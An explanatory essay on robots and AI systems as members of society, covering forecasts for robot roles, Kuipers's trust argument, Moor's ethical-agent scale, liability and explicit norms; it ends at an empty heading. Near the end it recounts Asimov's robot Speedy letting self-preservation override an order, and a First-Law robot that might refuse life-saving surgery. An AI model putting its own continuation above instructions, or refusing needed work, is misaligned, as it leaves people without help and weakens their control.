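# Robots and AI systems as members of society, and the roles that most need norms of conduct

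## The roles expected of robots and which have arrived

Machines increasingly work in places where people have to rely on what the machines will do next. A driverless taxi shares a junction with cyclists and other drivers, and a tutoring program answers a child's question while the parents are in another room. Some roboticists describe such machines as acting as members of society. The phrase refers to their position among people and does not imply that they have rights or moral responsibility. It raises the questions of which roles machines have taken on and what norms of conduct should apply to them in those roles. A norm of conduct is any standard that others expect an agent to follow, whether law, professional duty or custom.

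Benjamin Kuipers, in *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, a lecture he gave in 2016 to the Robo-Philosophy conference at Aarhus University, named six roles that robots and other AI systems were likely to fill in growing numbers:

- autonomous cars
- self-driving trucks
- intelligent wheelchairs for the elderly
- companions and helpers for the elderly
- teachers and caretakers for children
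- managers of complex distributed systems

A distributed system has many linked parts, such as power stations, servers or traders, and no single part controls how they behave together. A manager of such a system might decide which power station runs or which driver gets the next fare.

With the list, Kuipers asked how we can ensure that robots will behave well and how we can trust them. (His own answer is that a society depends on trust and robots would have to earn it.) He put no dates on the roles, and his abstract for the lecture described robots as already driving on the roads, helping to care for children and the elderly, and running infrastructure. That overstated progress in elder care, at least. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), AI100's expert panel report from the same year, found that little had happened in that field in fifteen years.

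### Robots, programs and supervision

In ordinary usage, a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or other things in response. Five of Kuipers's roles suggest a robot, though teaching and companionship depend less on a body than driving does. The sixth needs no body, because a program can balance a power grid by sending instructions to equipment. This is presumably why Kuipers wrote of robots "and other AIs".

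Language models are the main kind of bodiless AI system today, and the 2016 list has no category for them. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and produces language. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the model has learned how likely each possible next word is, given the question and the words of the reply so far. It therefore produces something that sounds like an answer but may not be accurate. Developers can connect a language model to tools such as a search engine or a payment system, which lets it take actions as well as write.

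"Driverless" here means that a vehicle operates on public roads with no human in it who is able or expected to drive. A taxi with an empty front seat counts as driverless even if someone in an office is helping it, but a taxi with a company employee in the front seat, ready to step in, does not.

Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three crews that support the cars of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Customer agents take calls from passengers. A second group looks at images from a car's cameras and gives it commands, for instance to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to shut a door that a passenger left open. None of these workers drives the cars remotely, but Brooks argues that the arrangement still falls short of level 4 automation, in which a car never needs a human to take over as long as it stays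 within its approved area and weather. He has a commercial stake in the comparison, since he contrasts Waymo with his own company's warehouse robots, which run without remote operators. His description of the crews does not depend on that comparison, though, and Waymo has acknowledged that its cars sometimes ask people for confirmation.

A human supervisor may sit in the vehicle, answer questions from a control room, or check the machine's work afterwards. The supervisor can correct the machine in each case, but how quickly they can do so and how much of its conduct they see vary greatly.

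### Two sets of forecasts with dates

Kuipers gave no dates, so we cannot tell from his list whether robots came early or late, but we can tell from two other sets of expectations from about the same time.

AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, is a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first panel, whose seventeen members forecast life in a typical North American city by 2030. That date is still more than three years away, so a good part of the forecast is not yet due.

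Brooks has worked in AI since 1976 and has founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published a long table of predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Some also give a year by which he expected the event, and a few read "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions fail only if the event comes early, so they count as correct even if it never comes, and a pessimist can score well this way. Brooks also grades his own predictions, though he publishes the original wording each time and admits his misses, most of which were too hopeful. His forecasts and the AI100 panel's are not fully independent, because he sat on that panel.

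### Cars and trucks

AI100's panel expected autonomous transport to be commonplace soon and cars to become better drivers than people. It also expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work. The panel cited, but did not endorse, an outside forecast of wide adoption by 2020, which turned out to be wrong. The car industry's own promises were wrong too. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by now, and Brooks reports that none of them has come true.

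His own predictions from 2018 were much slower:

- a first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021
- a service that picks up and drops off anywhere within some area of a major city, no earlier than 2032
- driverless taxis in fifty of the hundred biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028

The first of these predictions was right, since Cruise and Waymo did not reach that stage in San Francisco until around 2023. Brooks says even this didn't count, because Cruise admitted that people were intervening. He has already marked the third as correct, eighteen months early. Waymo served five US cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, and Brooks sees no way for it to grow fivefold the following year, which seems right given those numbers.

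The 2032 prediction is harder to score. Brooks conceded at the start of 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He still doesn't call the prediction a miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars are more limited than human drivers in where they will stop. Yet when he marked the fifty-city prediction in mid-2026, he agreed to count services with remote helpers to make the test easier for Waymo. If the same rule applies to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining objection is about where the cars stop. Most people would say he was too pessimistic in that prediction.

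The looser rule is also more useful for thinking about conduct, because a pedestrian at a crossing meets a car with nobody in it, whatever is happening in the control room. Brooks points out that bystanders cannot communicate with the car as they would with a driver.

The robotaxi came later than the industry promised and, on the looser reading, earlier than Brooks expected. The wider changes that the AI100 panel forecast, in car ownership and in where people live, would need far more than a service in a limited number of cities. The panel also expected self-driving trucks in its typical city by 2030, while Brooks made no separate prediction about them. Developers now use them to haul freight for paying customers on some US highway routes, but they are still far from common in the freight industry.

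### Care of the elderly

The AI100 panel had a strong reason to expect demand here, because the number of elderly people in the United States was expected to grow by more than half in fifteen years. Its forecasts fall into two groups, depending on whether the machine has to touch people.

Forecasts of technologies that don't involve touching people included home sensors that detect a change in mood or behaviour and alert a carer, health apps, better hearing aids, and automated transport for people who can no longer drive. Much of this has arrived, at least in part. Watches that detect a fall are ordinary consumer goods, and older people can call a robotaxi in cities that have them.

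The panel was more cautious about physical help. It expected smart devices to help with cooking and, if robots became good enough at handling objects, with dressing and using the toilet. It also expected intelligent walkers, wheelchairs and exoskeletons to let frail people do more.

The condition about handling objects has not been met. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a robot that could physically help people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would arrive no earlier than 2028. In January 2026 he noted that a few laboratories had shown robots doing one such task. By the middle of the year he was more skeptical, writing that nobody had demonstrated a robot doing even one task reliably. He now expects the robot he described to arrive much later than 2028.

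A carer has to hold a person up, give way when the person leans, and lift without hurting, and Brooks argues that no present robot can sense and control forces well enough to do this safely. Many companies now promote humanoid robots, which have two legs and a roughly human shape, for this job. The heavy ones are dangerous to stand near because they can fall, so makers are building lighter ones, which are too weak to support an adult. Ordinary houses are also hard for robots to move through. Brooks predicted that a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, steps and clutter included, would come no earlier than 2026, and he has seen none so far. Intelligent wheelchairs face the same problem, since a chair that stops short of an obstacle is much easier to build than one that finds its own way through a crowded flat.

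Machines learned to drive in city traffic before they learned to help someone out of bed. A comparison Brooks made about Tesla's plans partly explains why. Driving comes down to three controls: steering angle, engine torque and brake pressure. A humanoid has around eighty joints and has to balance as well. Helping someone out of bed also requires touching them, whereas a car does its job by avoiding contact with people.

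### Teaching, company and management

The AI100 panel was cautious about education, and it has turned out mostly right. It expected tutoring programs to spread considerably in classrooms and homes by 2030, with human teachers still necessary. It had in mind intelligent tutoring systems, each built for one subject. For example, the Carnegie Cognitive Tutor, which US high schools used for mathematics, gave pupils a hint when they got stuck and then feedback tailored to their answers. The panel thought schools had been slow to buy such systems because they lacked money and good evidence that the systems worked.

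Brooks made no prediction about teaching. His closest prediction was for a conversational agent that keeps track of a long shared history and avoids obvious repetition, with a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and products in 2025. He gives this half credit because chatbots now avoid obvious repetition, but in January 2026 he still judged their memory of past conversations inadequate and called his own date too optimistic. That judgment is strict, since several chatbots do store notes about a user between conversations. Another of his predictions is more relevant to minding children. He does not expect a robot to understand the existence of other people as a six-year-old does until at least 2050.

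Tutoring did spread, but through general-purpose language models, which nobody on the panel described. The panel had assumed that AI systems are specialised, and that each application takes years of focused research and its own design. But the same language model can help a pupil with fractions, keep a lonely person company and, with tools attached, schedule deliveries for a business. Language models are now used in three of Kuipers's six roles (companion, teacher and manager), and none of these uses needs a robot. Brooks came closest to foreseeing this. He predicted in 2018 that the field would agree between 2023 and 2027 on a next big thing after deep learning, and that somebody had already published the key paper. Both parts held, though he says he had no idea it would be language models.

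The manager's role was the first of the six that AI filled in practice. In 2016, the AI100 panel already described cities that used AI to time traffic lights and adjust road tolls, and ride-hailing companies whose software matched drivers to passengers and set fares. These systems drew little attention as robots, perhaps because people don't see them.

### Where each role stands

The table gives each role one of four labels. "Paid public service" means the public can buy the service. "On sale" means the public or an institution can buy the product. A "pilot" runs on a limited scale, sometimes for paying customers, while its developer is still proving that it works. "In use under human supervision" means organisations depend on the system day to day and keep staff who can overrule it. Two of Kuipers's roles combine an easier job with a much harder one, and their labels describe the easier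 one. Trucks are the hardest to label because some already earn money.

| Role | Status, October 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cars | Paid public service | Passengers can hail cars with no driver in several US cities; remote staff help when a car gets stuck |
| Self-driving trucks | Pilot | Developers run freight on selected highway routes; driverless trucks remain rare elsewhere |
| Intelligent wheelchairs | On sale | Buyers can get chairs that sense obstacles; chairs that find their own way work mainly in mapped buildings such as airports |
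| Companions and helpers for the elderly | On sale | Companion robots and chatbots offer conversation; no product lifts, washes or dresses people across a range of tasks |
| Teachers and caretakers for children | On sale | Schools and families buy tutoring software; no robot takes sole charge of children |
| Managers of distributed systems | In use under human supervision | Software sets prices, routes and schedules; people set its limits and can step in |

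## What it means for a machine to act as a member of society

Here, a member of society is an agent whose choices others must rely on and adjust to. *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) defines an agent as anything, natural or artificial, that perceives its environment, builds an internal representation of it and acts to pursue its goals. It defines a society as a collection of agents that share an environment and interact, so each has to take account of what the others do. Neither definition mentions feelings, rights or blame, so a machine can be an agent in a society without anyone settling whether it has a mind.

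### The argument from trust

Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, argues that machines in this position have to follow social norms. The argument has five steps:

1. A society gains resources when its members cooperate.
2. Cooperation requires trust.
3. Trusting others means accepting that they could harm you, because you expect that they won't.
4. Social norms, which include morality, law and plain convention, discourage people from exploiting those who trust them.
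5. Robots that take part in society must therefore be able to follow its norms and earn its members' trust.

Kuipers treats morality as a means by which a society makes its members trustworthy enough to cooperate. His simplest example is a road with no rule about which side to drive on. Drivers would have to crawl along watching everyone else, and they would still crash. Once everyone keeps to the right, they can all travel faster and more safely.

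Hardly anyone disputes that cooperation is beneficial, but the claim that it requires trust is more controversial. In a 2005 book, Cook, Hardin and Levi argued that much cooperation involves no trust, which they defined as a belief that the other party cares about your interests. Kuipers replies that he means something weaker by trust. A driver who goes through a green light doesn't assume that drivers on the cross street care about her, but she is still vulnerable to them. He also accepts that a credible threat of punishment can produce cooperation without trust by removing the risk. That exception matters more for machines than he suggests, because inspections, fences and fines for manufacturers can protect people from a machine that nobody trusts.

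The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that morality is more than a way of getting people to cooperate. Norms about the treatment of dead bodies, for example, seem to be moral without serving that purpose. Kuipers agrees that ethics has other functions, and he accepts that some norms, such as customs of dress, mark who belongs to a group and so encourage discrimination against outsiders. Someone therefore has to choose which of the norms around it a robot should follow.

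Finally, Kuipers writes that a robot that cannot meet the responsibilities of a member of society will lose the chance to take part. The robot won't mind, but its designer, manufacturer or owner will, and he thinks this is enough to hold robots to the standard. That prediction is too optimistic, because exclusion works only where someone can enforce it. Programs that send spam have operated for decades without anyone's trust, since their owners profit anyway and nobody has managed to shut them out.

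### What a rule does to the Prisoner's Dilemma

Kuipers uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory, to show why norms are needed. The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the partner, or testify, which counts as defecting. The table gives Kuipers's payoffs as years in jail, which are negative because they are losses. Your result comes first in each pair.

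| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay silent** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **You testify** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If your partner stays silent, you get one year for staying silent and none for testifying. If your partner testifies, you get four years for staying silent and three for testifying. Testifying saves you a year in both cases, and your partner can reason the same way, so you both testify and serve three years each. You would have served one year each if you had both stayed silent. Game theorists call the outcome in which both testify a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

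This matters for robots because the leading AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that maximises its expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A programmer could define utility to include everyone's welfare, but Kuipers points out that this is difficult and that in practice utility usually represents the agent's own reward, in which case the machine will testify.

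*Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) offers the rule "Don't rat on your partner!" The rule removes the bottom row of the table for you and the right-hand column for your partner, leaving only the cell in which each of you serves a year. In his lecture abstract, Kuipers describes this as turning the dilemma into a different game with an obvious best solution.

The rule has to bind both players, though. If it binds only you, your partner will testify to serve no time instead of one year, and you will serve four years instead of the three you would have served with no rule. A company that builds considerate machines can lose to a less scrupulous rival in the same way, which is a reason for norms that cover a whole industry. Kuipers recognises that some people will break any rule, and that societies pay for police and courts and shun free riders to make the rest comply.

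Kuipers later suggested a second repair, which changes the payoffs and leaves both choices open. A player gains 1 for staying silent and loses 1 for testifying, to represent the value of being trustworthy:

| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay silent** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **You testify** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Silence is now better whatever your partner does, but only because the adjustment is larger than the benefit of testifying. Testifying used to save one year, and the adjustment shifts the comparison by two years in favor of silence. If testifying had saved three years, it would still be the better choice. A flat prohibition doesn't have this weakness, but it also applies when there is a good reason to break it.

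Some readers will object that the second table is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kuipers says he intended this, because when rational choices lead to an obviously bad result, the model has probably left something out. A more serious problem is that the prisoners' cooperation may harm the public, since two guilty people serve less time. Rules that help the members of a group trust each other can harm people outside it. For example, if two shops' pricing programs cooperate by never undercutting each other, customers pay higher prices.

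The tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968, extends the problem to large groups. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $10 but does $20 of damage to the grazing, spread equally over all ten. The owner gains $10 and loses $2, so adding the cow makes sense. If all ten do this, each gains $10 and loses $20. A limit on grazing, which is the solution Kuipers gives, leaves all of them better off.

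Kuipers regards trust as a resource that people can use up in this way. Machines may use it up faster. In *Beyond Asimov* (2016), a Robohub article for general readers, he notes that robots of one kind may be exact duplicates, so if one earns or loses people's trust, they all could. One manufacturer's bad decision could then harm every owner of the same model.

### Responsibility, legal personhood and moral concern

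Membership in this sense is easy to confuse with three other kinds of status. An agent has moral responsibility if others can fairly blame or praise it for what it does. Legal personhood lets an entity own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. An entity has a claim to moral concern if others ought to consider its interests for its own sake.

Torrance (2009), in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, distinguishes moral producers, which have duties towards others, from moral consumers, which have needs or rights that others ought to respect. Chickens are consumers, if we think cruelty to them is wrong, but nobody thinks they have duties. Torrance suggests that some robots could be the reverse, with responsibilities towards us but no claims on us, because they feel nothing. He recognises that many philosophers would deny that such a machine has genuine duties, so he proposes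 a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral expectations about how robots should treat people and how people should treat robots.

Kuipers also says it is unclear whether robots will ever be able to take moral or legal responsibility for their actions, by which he means caring about the loss of life, freedom or resources that might follow. Punishment affects people partly because they care about these losses.

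Legal personhood is different again, because lawmakers can grant it to whatever they like. Saudi Arabia named the humanoid robot Sophia an honorary citizen (Nyholm, 2023, *Social Robots and Society*), and critics complained that its makers presented it as far more intelligent than it was. The honour didn't make the robot more reliable. Scholars still debate more serious proposals. *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars* (Rivers, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, is about legal personhood for autonomous AI.

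### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the Dartmouth College philosopher Moor (2009) gives a finer scale for the moral abilities of machines. It covers software as well as physical robots.

- **Ethical impact agents** do things that have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
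- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and often limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day.
- **Explicit ethical agents** can identify what matters ethically in many different situations, apply general principles and resolve conflicts between them. Moor's examples come from fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
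- **Full ethical agents** can make the same judgements and also have consciousness, intentions and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

Moor's word "explicit" describes how the machine reasons, while an explicit norm is one that somebody has stated in advance, in words or code. A machine can follow an explicit norm without being an explicit ethical agent. The cash machine's withdrawal limit is an explicit norm, because a programmer wrote it down and an auditor can check it, but the machine is only an implicit ethical agent, because it does not weigh the limit against anything.

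A machine can be a member of society without being an explicit agent. A robotaxi that brakes for pedestrians because its developers trained and tested it to do so can be an implicit agent and still deserve a pedestrian's trust. Moor thought implicit agents were too modest a goal for the field and argued that it should aim for explicit ones. He proposed judging explicit agents partly by whether they could persuasively justify their decisions. That test is less useful now because language models write fluent justifications on request, and a persuasive justification need not describe how the system reached its decision.

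According to *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Anthony Beavers rejected Moor's scale as too centred on human beings. He preferred to call anything that does the right thing a moral agent, regardless of how it comes to do so, and to keep "responsible moral agent" as a separate category. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's categories still capture what matters under the European Union's AI Act and liability rules.

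### Five test cases

A definition of membership should exclude some things that people rely on, such as bridges and kettles. These five cases test whether it does.

| Case | Member of society? | Who usually answers for harm | Legal person? | Claim to moral concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | No | Owner, maker or maintenance firm | No | No |
| Trading program | Yes, if it has real discretion | The firm that runs it | No | No |
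| Guide dog | Yes | Handler or owner | No | Yes |
| Company | Yes | The company, sometimes its directors | Yes | Not apart from its people |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Operator or maker | No | No |

People trust a lift with their lives, but only as they trust a rope, because an ordinary lift answers calls in a fixed order and has almost no choices to make. Kuipers similarly excludes the nodes of a communications network from his definition of an agent because they have so little freedom to decide. A bank of lifts that predicts demand and sends cars to wait on busy floors comes closer to being a member of society, which suggests that membership is a matter of degree.

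A trading program monitors the market, chooses what to buy and sell, and changes the prices everyone else faces, even though it has no body and most of the people it affects don't know it exists. In his Robohub article, Kuipers cites a "flash crash" in which high-speed trading systems responded to unusual conditions and to one another until the market fell by billions of dollars. None of these programs was built to cause a crash. A program that simply sells a share when the share's price falls below a level set by the owner is more like the lift.

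The guide dog shows that a member of society does not have to understand morality. A blind person follows the dog across a road, and a well-trained dog will refuse a command to step out in front of a car. If the dog makes a mistake, nobody blames it. The philosopher John Sullins has compared dogs with machines when discussing whether robots can be moral agents. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, criticises the use of this analogy to support treating robots as morally responsible. Her criticism does not apply here, because the guide dog is used only to show that people can rely on an agent that bears no blame. The dog also feels pain, so it has a claim to concern that the robotaxi lacks.

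People often cite companies as a precedent for giving machines legal personhood, because companies have it without being conscious. The comparison is limited because a court can fine a company that has assets, and the humans who run it have reason to avoid the fine. If a robotaxi with no money had the same status, an injured passenger would have nobody to collect damages from.

A robotaxi clearly acts as a member of society because it chooses when to pull out and how much room to leave, and everyone nearby has to adjust. It remains a member when a remote worker gives it advice, just as a learner driver is still a road user with an instructor in the next seat.

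### Robots as tools

Many researchers dislike talk of robots as members of society. In September 2010, a group of experts drafted five principles for robotics at a retreat held by two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Boden, Bryson and colleagues published the principles with a commentary in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). They describe robots as tools and products, and their second principle begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." They object to Asimov's laws because these address robots as if they were people, when any law must really apply to the people who design, sell and use robots.

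Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and one of the drafters, has defended this view longest. In *Robots should be slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that treating robots as persons dehumanises real people and leads to poor decisions about resources and responsibility. In a later commentary, *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalled that the academics at the retreat saw robots' charm as the greatest moral hazard robots pose, because people are so eager to identify with machines that a company or government could escape blame by presenting a robot as the responsible party. She adds that people own robots and it is wrong to own a person, so nobody should build a robot that is a person. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she extends this to any AI system towards which we would have obligations.

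Kuipers can accept most of this and still keep his conclusion. A law requiring manufacturers to build cars that stop at red lights binds the manufacturers, but they cannot obey it without a description of what the car must do. Boden and colleagues themselves want people to design and operate robots so that the robots comply with existing law. Their view identifies who is responsible for meeting a norm of conduct, but someone still has to write the norm.

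This reply is less complete when a machine changes after its maker has sold it. Boden and colleagues recognise that robots may learn, and that users may make them do things no designer foresaw. They say that designers should think ahead, owners should supervise, and responsibility always rests with one or more humans. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, in *Robots*, propose giving the machine a share of the responsibility too. This "functional responsibility" means that people assign the machine a morally significant task and correct it when it fails, while designers and users keep all their own duties. People already treat faulty components in safety-critical systems in much the same way, and the word "responsibility" may add nothing except the confusion that Bryson fears.

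### The case against artificial moral agents

An artificial moral agent is a machine whose makers have given it some capacity for moral reasoning. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons researchers usually give for building one. Researchers argue that the machine would prevent harm, win public trust and stop people from using it immorally. They also argue that it might reason better than humans do, and that building it would teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins concluded that none of these reasons justifies building such machines.

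Kuipers bases his argument on harm and trust, so the criticism applies to him directly. A lawnmower that stops its blade when someone lifts it prevents harm without any moral reasoning. People also rely on machines they know cannot reason morally, because they trust the manufacturer and the inspectors. His argument shows that society needs machines it can count on, but not that those machines must think about right and wrong.

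Several machine ethicists answered their critics in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). One reply is that "moral reasoning" in an engineering project can mean merely that the machine chooses between alternatives under constraints that people regard as moral. Objections to the idea of full, responsible moral agents don't apply to such a machine, which is a "morally sensitive" tool whose morality lies entirely with the humans who made it and judge it.

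That reply succeeds, but it makes the project sound much less ambitious. It also leaves open how much constraints alone can achieve. Kuipers thinks that simple rules only roughly match the situations a machine will meet, so his design for ethical decisions adds learning from experience. Whether a machine needs to learn this way depends on its work. An engineer can list nearly everything a lawnmower has to avoid, but nobody has managed to write such a list for nursing.

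### Liability

Calling robots members of society may also make it harder to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. Nyholm describes an imagined case in which a care robot gives an old woman bad advice about what to wear for the weather, and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print saying that it accepts no blame and that customers use the robot at their own risk. No one had taken on a carer's duties, even though the robot filled that role.

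The tool view has a similar problem. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, observes that if only humans are responsible, then using a robot replaces a responsible agent with a machine that is not responsible. A human carer, for example, can feel ashamed, apologise and lose her job. Saying that "a human" is responsible for the robot does not identify which human, and there may be dozens of candidates.

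Boden and colleagues suggest a register of robots like Britain's register of cars, which records a keeper for every vehicle. It would give an injured person someone to approach first, though it would not settle every dispute, since a designer and a user might share the fault. Bryson compares a robot embedded in your house to an empty car that has crashed into it. You can trace the car's owner from its number plate.

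A register works well with written norms because it identifies whom to ask, and the norms establish what the machine should have done. Calling a machine a member of society therefore carries a real danger, but one that can be avoided if a named person or company accepts liability for the machine before it takes on a role. The small print in the care robot's contract would not meet this condition.

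### What still divides the two sides

In the Robohub article, Kuipers concedes that "behaving morally and well toward others is not the same as taking moral responsibility," and he reserves full responsibility for competent adult humans. We expect children, animals, corporations and robots to behave as well as they can. He offers this as a middle position between the EPSRC's view of robots as tools and the fear that superintelligent machines will take control of humanity's future.

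The remaining philosophical dispute is about whether a machine that behaved exactly like a moral agent would be one. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* reports that Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders tied moral responsibility to the ability to cause moral effects, given enough interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. It objects that such theories redefine responsibility without explaining why anyone should accept the new meaning. *Moral zombies* doubts that engineers will ever produce a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that even perfect behaviour would not be enough, because a virtuous person acts for the right reasons and a machine only infers patterns. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, by contrast, challenges the general view that robots cannot be responsible in the way that mature humans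 are. People can write norms for a robotaxi without settling this dispute, because a pedestrian needs to know what the car will do and whom to sue, and can find out both without knowing whether the car acts for the right reasons.

The practical disagreement is about how much discretion a machine should have where existing rules leave it a choice. Kuipers expects robots to learn how to behave much as children do, because no fixed set of rules will cover every case. Someone who follows Boden and Bryson has a reason to limit that discretion, since the maker or owner will have to answer for how the machine uses it. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, a maker who takes this view may want the car to stop and ask for instructions rather than decide for itself whether it may cross the solid line.

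## What an explicit norm of conduct is

The rule against crossing a solid line comes from traffic law, but drivers also follow many norms that no legislature passed. Norms get their authority from different sources. The state makes law and enforces it. A professional duty comes with an occupation, and an employer or professional body can discipline someone who neglects it. No official enforces a custom, but other people may complain or keep their distance when someone breaks it.

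Law, duty and custom can all apply to a single situation. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle asks what a robot nurse should do when a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the supervising doctor is unavailable. Law restricts who may prescribe the drug. A nurse has a professional duty to relieve pain but also to follow the prescription, and custom shapes how the nurse speaks to the patient while they wait.

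An explicit norm is one that somebody has stated in words or code before the event, so that others can check conduct against it. People follow an implicit norm from habit or pick it up from examples, without a written statement. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from restaurant kitchens, where assistants pass a knife to the chef handle first and don't walk up behind the chef with it unannounced. Kitchen staff mostly know these norms without a written rule. Sarathy and colleagues turned the handle-first norm into a rule for a robot, which should hold the knife by the blade and point the handle at the other person. They then added an exception that allows holding the handle when the blade is dirty.

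Any kind of norm can be explicit or implicit. An escalator sign that reads "Stand on the right" makes a custom explicit. A law that requires drivers to take due care is in writing, but a court still has to decide what a careful driver would have done. Explicitness is a matter of degree, and a reasonable test is whether someone who didn't help write the norm could use it to tell if a given act complied. "Be considerate" mostly fails this test, while "Stop for a school bus that is loading children" passes. Robotaxis have broken the school bus rule even though it is explicit.

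Malle describes two ways people learn norms. Infants notice what usually happens and how strongly others react when someone does something else. Observation doesn't work for a norm against something people hardly ever do, or for the norms of a place the learner has never been, so somebody has to teach those directly. A robot that learns from recordings has the same problem, because it could watch thousands of hours of kitchen work and never see anyone scolded for sneaking up behind the chef with a knife.

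### Whom a norm addresses

A traffic code tells the driver to stop at a red light, but a driverless car has no obvious driver. One solution is to attach norms to roles. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, write a norm as a qualifier such as "must", "must not" or "before", applied to one or more triples. Each triple consists of a role, an action, and an object or second role:

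- must((buyer, pay, seller))
- before((customer, pays, money), (waiter, serves, food))

A separate step, called grounding, assigns actual agents to the roles and actual objects to the things named in the norms. The rules of football can then govern children in a meadow with trees for goalposts, or a team of robots. On this approach, nobody has to rewrite "the driver must stop" when software takes over the driving.

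Grounding identifies who performs the action, but not who is responsible for it. A complete set of norms for red lights would require the car to stop, forbid its maker from selling a car that fails to stop in tests, and require its operator to withdraw cars with a known fault.

A norm may also need to state whose interests the machine serves. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a robot in someone's home works for that person, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. For example, an instruction to keep the user's information private is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the user's daughter, who pays for the robot, may see it.

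### Whether people apply the same norms to robots

Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people expect different conduct from a robot and a human in the same role, which we wouldn't predict if norms attach to roles. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants judged a human or a robot in a version of the trolley problem, in which the agent can save four people by causing the death of one. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one person, and blamed it more if it didn't. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

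Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, ran three follow-up studies, the first with 633 people. In their story, a train without brakes is about to kill four miners, and a repairman, a robot or a stationary AI system can switch it to a side rail where it will kill one. Each participant read that the agent had either switched the train or left it alone, and rated the agent's blame on a sliding scale. Pictures showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid. As before, people blamed the mechanical-looking robot more for inaction than for action, the reverse of the pattern for humans, but this difference from humans disappeared when the robot looked humanoid. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) similarly found that people judged machines more as they judge humans when the machines seemed more human-like.

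Malle and Scheutz report that the effect can vanish when the wording emphasises the victims, and that about 30% of participants in the original studies rejected the idea of a machine as a moral agent. People may also prefer that machines not make such choices at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found this aversion in driving, legal, medical and military decisions, and traced it partly to a belief that machines lack a complete mind.

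Dilemmas about runaway trains are also a poor guide to everyday conduct. Kuipers argues that a self-driving car will almost never have to choose between two deaths, and will far more often face near misses that it can avoid by slowing down early. Still, the experiments are a reason to write down norms for robots. If changing a machine's casing changes what people expect of it, its designers cannot rely on the public's unstated expectations to decide how it should behave.

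### Asimov's Three Laws

The best-known explicit norms for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", a short story from 1942:

1. A robot must not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let a human come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

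The laws are written as a ranking, but in the story that introduces them they work as weights, and they break down. A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch a vital fuel on Mercury, but the fuel source is dangerous to it. Under a strict ranking, Speedy should go ahead, because obedience outranks self-preservation. But someone gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law because the robot was expensive. Speedy runs in circles at the distance from the fuel where the two laws balance, until a man deliberately puts himself in danger to trigger the First Law.

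*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot following the First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The law also forbids letting the patient die, so both choices break it, and it gives no way to decide between them. Most of the difficult judgement is in deciding what counts as "harm", which the laws don't define. Kuipers notes that most of the stories in *I, Robot* are about unintended consequences of this kind.

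### Rules with triggers and exceptions

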